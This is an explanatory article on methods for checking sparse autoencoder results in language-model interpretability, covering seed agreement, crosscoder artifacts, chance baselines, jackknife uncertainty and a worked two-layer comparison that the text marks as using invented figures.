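Agreement between seeds can help detect that an SAE was trained on a randomly initialised model, which interpretability scores can miss. Gerasimov and colleagues applied their SAE recipe to a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialised one, and measured how often latents reappeared across seeds. On the trained model, a large share of latents was stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. On the random model, the stable share collapsed, leaving most latents unstable, but the SAEs could still get high interpretability scores.

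The low agreement is somewhat surprising if latents in random models mostly respond to single words, because every run receives the same activations and could find the same words. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so each run would have to leave out or combine many tokens, and runs could differ in how they did this. If this is right, much wider SAEs might agree better on the random model, and the contrast with the trained one would be smaller. The SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on Pythia-6.9B had over 200,000 latents, so the two studies do not show how scores and agreement compare at the same width.

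Seed agreement should also detect the soft-frozen decoder. Suppose two such SAEs start from different random directions, and training moves one latent in each as far as the constraint allows towards the same feature. The two latents have only their components of 0.6 along that feature in common, so their cosine similarity is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. In the ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2, about three-quarters of the latents had a match above 0.7. Most of those latents must have moved well away from their random starting directions, which an interpretability score would not have shown.

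## Checks that separate model structure from recipe effects

A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on two models, usually to find out what fine-tuning changed. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat-tuned version. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them turned out to be effects of the penalty.

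### How an L1 penalty produced false differences

For each input, a crosscoder computes one list of activations *f*ⱼ, but each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\tilde h^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \tilde h^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ^base‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ^chat‖). If a latent is useless for the base model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

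$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{chat}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)}\right)$$

The value is 0.5 when the base and chat directions have equal lengths, and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if the value is above 0.9. But the base direction can have length zero even when the base model represents the concept.

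Complete shrinkage is one reason a crosscoder latent can look chat-only when the base model also represents the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6. As in an ordinary L1 SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by λ/2, or 0.3. The chat contribution falls to 0.7 and the base contribution falls to zero, so the latent looks chat-only even though the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

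The other cause is latent decoupling, where a chat-only latent and a base-only latent fire together in place of one shared latent. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. A shared latent with a unit-length direction for each model has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, before multiplying by λ. The two separate latents give the same reconstruction, and their penalty is also 1 + 1 = 2, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

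To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent's activations and its chat direction, and find the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors *y*:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - y_i\|^2$$

They calculate β for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. For the error ratio, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. For the reconstruction ratio, it is the crosscoder's reconstruction. The examples above give these values, ignoring shrinkage in the last row:

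| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 1 |

A latent counts as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. The crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which is the pattern decoupling would produce. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some may represent concepts that the two models use differently.

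A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length, and a decoupled pair uses two active latents where a shared latent uses one. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer chat-only latents than the other crosscoder, and most of them passed. Both crosscoders had an L0 of 100, so a difference in sparsity cannot explain the result.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ in half by rank. Near the start of a response, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by Δ did not identify the useful ones, but ranking them by the two ratios did.

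The ratios use the chat direction for both models, so they can miss a concept that the base model represents along a different direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat tuning from an older one that now fires in new contexts.

### Seeds with independent starts

Repeating a run with several seeds shows which results depend on chance, but it cannot reveal an error that the recipe produces every time. New seeds alone would probably not have exposed the crosscoder problem, since Minder and colleagues found similar effects in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained.

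The test also requires different starting weights. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a seed check on SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that processes images and text. The two runs differed in seed and data order, and more than 99.5% of latents had their best match at the same index in the other run. With independent starts, only about one of the 16,384 latents would match at the same index by chance. The runs almost certainly began from the same dictionary, so the check shows how little the latents moved apart, not whether separate starts lead to the same latents. Researchers can check for a shared start by calculating the share of same-index matches, which requires no further training.

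Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs that started apart move towards each other. Plotting agreement from step zero separates the two, and such a plot revealed the shared start of archetypal SAEs. If the starts are independent, the curve should begin at chance level. In their work on aligned training, Brzozowski and Chung argue that because the gain in agreement appears early, it is not merely an effect of initialisation. An early gain is weak evidence by itself, and the values at step zero are more informative, because a difference in the starting weights would also show up early.

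The curve can also show temporary agreement. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that resetting dead latents raised the average nearest-match similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity later fell below the level reached without resetting. One possible reason for the early rise is that resetting methods often point dead latents at poorly reconstructed inputs, which may be the same in every run.

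A curve that rises from chance rules out inherited agreement, but the runs could still be converging on the same blends or absorbed latents rather than on the language model's features.

A few seeds can give a reasonable estimate of average agreement, but identifying the stable latents takes many more, such as the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues used.

### How much agreement arises by chance

Even random dictionaries agree to some extent, because a nearest-match score keeps the best of thousands of candidates for each latent. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. The largest of *F* such values is approximately

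$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula gives √(19.4/768), or about 0.16. This is the leading term and slightly overestimates the average, which is about 0.14. Liu derives a more exact baseline from the same idea and reports predictions within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

Comparison with random dictionaries matters most for average similarities. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never pass the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, which is 19 standard deviations from zero. In small models, chance accounts for more of the similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents on a tiny language model with 64-dimensional activations. The average nearest-match cosine was 0.435, compared with about 0.29 for random dictionaries of that size.

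Each measure needs its own chance baseline. One-to-one matching lowers the baseline because latents cannot share a counterpart, and absolute cosines raise it because opposite directions also count as similar. The simplest way to get the right baseline is to run the same matching code on random dictionaries.

The chance level is higher still when activations vary more in some directions than in others. Training pulls latents towards the directions with the most variation, so latents from two SAEs end up in the same region even if they represent different features. If they occupied only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.44 instead of 0.16. A large average activation has a similar effect if the latents include it, as the uncentred cluster centres of archetypal SAEs do.

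A stricter baseline uses random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, so they vary most where the activations do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses such directions in some of its frozen baselines, with the covariance estimated from 100,000 tokens. Agreement above this baseline cannot come only from the covariance of the activations, but the training recipe may still have produced the shared latents.

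#### Reconstruction settles first

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every agreement score with its own random-dictionary baseline. In training with limited compute and stored activations, reconstruction could appear converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training increased decoder agreement, but agreement in firing and in effects on the model lagged behind.

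Liu found a similar delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but decoder similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. Multiples of chance are hard to compare between models because chance similarity depends on the number of latents and dimensions. For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, 2.44 times chance would be only about 0.35.

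*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end. At that stage, most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values, which may explain why reconstruction settles first. Two independent runs at this stage could both reconstruct well while agreeing little more than random dictionaries do.

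#### Agreement in firing

Latents with similar decoder directions can fire differently. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs that differed in width or sparsity. In two comparisons, only 43% and 39% of pairs with a cosine above 0.7 had their strongest activation on the same token. For pairs above 0.9, the shares were 60% and 52%. This is a strict test, because two latents that usually fire together may still peak on different tokens.

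Latents can also have similar activations without having similar decoder vectors. In the tiny model that Suvorikova and colleagues studied, only 1% of latents had a decoder match of at least 0.7, but around 30% had an activation match that high. Measuring both on held-out text avoids mistaking one kind of agreement for the other. Neither kind shows that two latents have the same effect on the model's output.

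### Ten pairs from five seeds

The ten pairs formed from five SAEs are not independent observations, because each SAE belongs to four pairs. One unusual run therefore affects four of the ten results.

Suvorikova and colleagues used their optimal-transport measure to compare how much SAEs disagreed on stories about families and on stories about animals. Disagreement was 0.0264 higher on the family stories, averaged over the ten pairs. The ten differences range from 0.017 to 0.035, and the standard error of their mean is about 0.0018 if they are treated as independent.

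To account for the shared seeds, the researchers used a jackknife, which leaves out one seed at a time:

1. Remove one SAE and average the six remaining pairs. Removing seed 101 raises the average difference to 0.0296, while removing seed 104 lowers it to 0.0236.
2. Repeat this for each of the *n* seeds, which gives *n* averages.
3. Add up the squared distances of these averages from their mean, multiply by (*n* − 1)/*n*, and take the square root.

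The resulting standard error is 0.0038, about twice the naive figure. The 95% interval runs from 0.016 to 0.037, so the difference is still clearly above zero, but its size is much less certain than it appears from the ten pairs.

The naive standard error underestimates the uncertainty by a larger factor as the number of seeds grows. If each pair's value were the sum of one contribution from each SAE, the naive standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.4 with five seeds and 4.6 with 20. More seeds help if the calculation treats each seed as the unit. With 20 seeds, the jackknife standard error fell to 0.0013.

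The jackknife covers variation between seeds. The choice of evaluation documents adds separate uncertainty, with a standard error of 0.0018 in this experiment. Neither figure measures how the result would change with another SAE design or width.

### A grid of widths and sparsity levels

In a factorial design, researchers train an SAE at every combination of width and sparsity (L0), as Huang and colleagues did on GPT-2 small. To compare two layers, they need to train the same grid of SAEs on each. If the difference between the layers has the same sign at every combination, it does not depend on one particular choice of width or L0.

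*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that common features reappear in every larger SAE, and researchers can also use a grid to test this. They can sort the latents of the smallest SAE by firing frequency and record how many have a match at every larger width. The match rate between two seeds at the same width serves as a baseline. The prediction holds if common latents reappear almost as often across widths as across seeds, and it fails if many of them keep splitting.

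Comparing cells in the grid cannot reveal a problem that affects all of them. For example, every crosscoder in a grid trained with an L1 penalty could show complete shrinkage. The choice of training activations could also cause such a problem. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with ones chosen to be diverse. The diverse samples gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but the random samples preserved the model's predictions better.

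### Matching L0 and explained variance

Two SAEs with the same L0 often differ in explained variance, and vice versa. Researchers can therefore train each SAE at several sparsity levels and compare them both at equal L0 and at equal explained variance. A difference that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come only from one SAE activating more latents or reconstructing better. If the difference changes sign between the two comparisons, the conclusion depends on which metric the researcher holds fixed.

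Even perfect reconstruction does not determine an SAE's latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations along a single direction, *v*. If two latents lie 60° from *v* on opposite sides and fire equally, their components perpendicular to *v* cancel, and they reconstruct *v* exactly. A second SAE can do the same with two latents whose perpendicular components are at right angles to those of the first pair. Each latent in one SAE then has a cosine similarity of cos² 60° = 0.25 with each latent in the other. If the latents lie 80° from *v* instead, the similarity is 0.03. Both SAEs have zero error and use two active latents, so L0 and explained variance cannot distinguish them.

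### Random models and known features

An SAE trained on a randomised language model shows how much of a statistic can arise when the language model has learned nothing. If the statistic differs for the trained model, the difference is harder to interpret, because it may come from the average or spread of the activations instead of the number of features.

Synthetic data can test whether a recipe finds features known to be present. If a recipe fails on simple data, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, but success may not carry over. Settings such as *k* also need as much care as they do on real data. On the *SynthSAEBench* data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest TopK latent rose from 0.64 to 0.83 when *k* increased from 20 to 100. A ranking of recipes at one *k* could therefore reflect the choice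 of *k*.

### Interventions matched for firing

Removing latents that fire often usually does more damage than removing latents that fire rarely, so a fair comparison between groups should remove similar amounts of activity. The four-to-one ratio that Gerasimov and colleagues used for unstable and stable latents does this only roughly. Pairing each latent with one from the other group that has a similar firing frequency and average activation would match them more closely.

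Minder and colleagues compared two halves with equal numbers of latents, but the latents in one half may have fired more often or more strongly than those in the other. This could account for some of the gap between 50% and 6%.

A matched intervention rules out activity alone as the explanation for a group's effect. It can still miss latents that matter on only a few tokens, and latents that carry the same information as others.

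### A worked comparison of two layers

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on each of two layers. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, and the activations are not centred. Layer A has 12,000 live latents and layer B has 9,000, so the researcher suspects that layer A represents more features. The follow-up runs all use centred activations, with the same width and L0 unless stated otherwise. All the figures are invented.

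| Check | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents, original recipe | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Live latents after centring, mean of five seeds | 12,200 | 11,000 |
| Live latents at a width of 8,192 | 8,000 | 7,800 |
| Live latents at a width of 32,768 | 17,000 | 19,500 |
| Live latents when both SAEs explain 85% of the variance | 12,200 | 12,600 |
| Latents with a match in all four other runs | 6,000 | 6,100 |
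| Live latents on a randomised model | 10,900 | 10,800 |
| Live latents on synthetic data with 14,000 features | 12,100 | 11,200 |

Centring reduces the gap in live features from 3,000 to 1,200, so most of the original gap came from layer B's large average activation. The remaining gap is not due to the seed. Each SAE has its own live count, so five seeds give five observations per layer. If the counts vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 200, the standard error of the difference is about 130, far below 1,200.

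The grid results contradict the original claim. Layer B has more live latents at the largest width, which suggests the smaller SAEs were too small for all its latents. Matching explained variance also reverses the order. At an L0 of 64, layer B's SAE explains only 78% of the variance. It reaches 85% at an L0 of about 110, where more of its latents are live.

Both layers have nearly as many live latents on the randomised model as on the trained one, so the high counts are weak evidence of learned features. However, the untrained architecture does not explain the gap of 1,200.

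Both synthetic datasets contain exactly 14,000 features, but each has the covariance of a different layer. The recipe still produces 900 more live latents on the dataset with layer A's covariance, so differences in covariance could account for most of the gap between the layers.

Finally, the researcher removes 1,000 of layer A's latents that have no match in any other run, which raises the next-token loss by 0.001. Removing recurring latents with the same total activity raises it by 0.01. The latents specific to one run add to the count but contribute little to the model's predictions.

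The original SAEs had more live latents for layer A, but the checks give no reason to think that layer A represents more features. That claim would be stronger if layer A had also had more live latents across the grid and in both matched comparisons, and if the synthetic data had shown no gap. Even then, the difference might arise because one layer's features split more readily than the other's.

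Similar checks could test published comparisons. For example, Bereska and colleagues report that the number of effective features per neuron in Pythia-70M peaks in the early MLP layers and then declines.

### What to report and what it costs

Song and colleagues recommend reporting agreement between runs as a standard result alongside reconstruction and sparsity. For others to interpret that agreement, a paper needs to include:

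- the language model, layer, text, number of training tokens and preprocessing
- the width, L0 and explained variance, with the other settings tried
- what differed between seeds, the agreement at step zero, and the share of matches with the same index
- the definition of a live latent, including the window of tokens
- the matching rule, the directions compared, the threshold and the chance level
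- agreement in firing on held-out text
- uncertainty calculated with seeds, not pairs, as the unit

Jedryszek and Crook report three measures of agreement: the average nearest-match similarity, the share of latents with a match above 0.7, and the share that meets the strict rule. Their counts of live latents are not comparable with those of most other studies, because they do not define a live latent by whether it fires.

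A grid of three widths and three sparsity levels takes nine training runs per layer. Four more seeds at the central setting, one run with different preprocessing and one on a randomised model bring the total to 15 per layer, or 30 for a comparison of two layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training an SAE on 500 million tokens takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, 30 runs take about 360 GPU-hours, plus a small amount for synthetic data. Five seeds in every cell of both grids would take 90 runs, or about 1,080 GPU-hours.

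Testing a claim about a single SAE could start with five runs: three with different seeds, one at another width and one at another sparsity level. Random dictionaries, the index check and the jackknife require no training, and the agreement curve requires only saved checkpoints.
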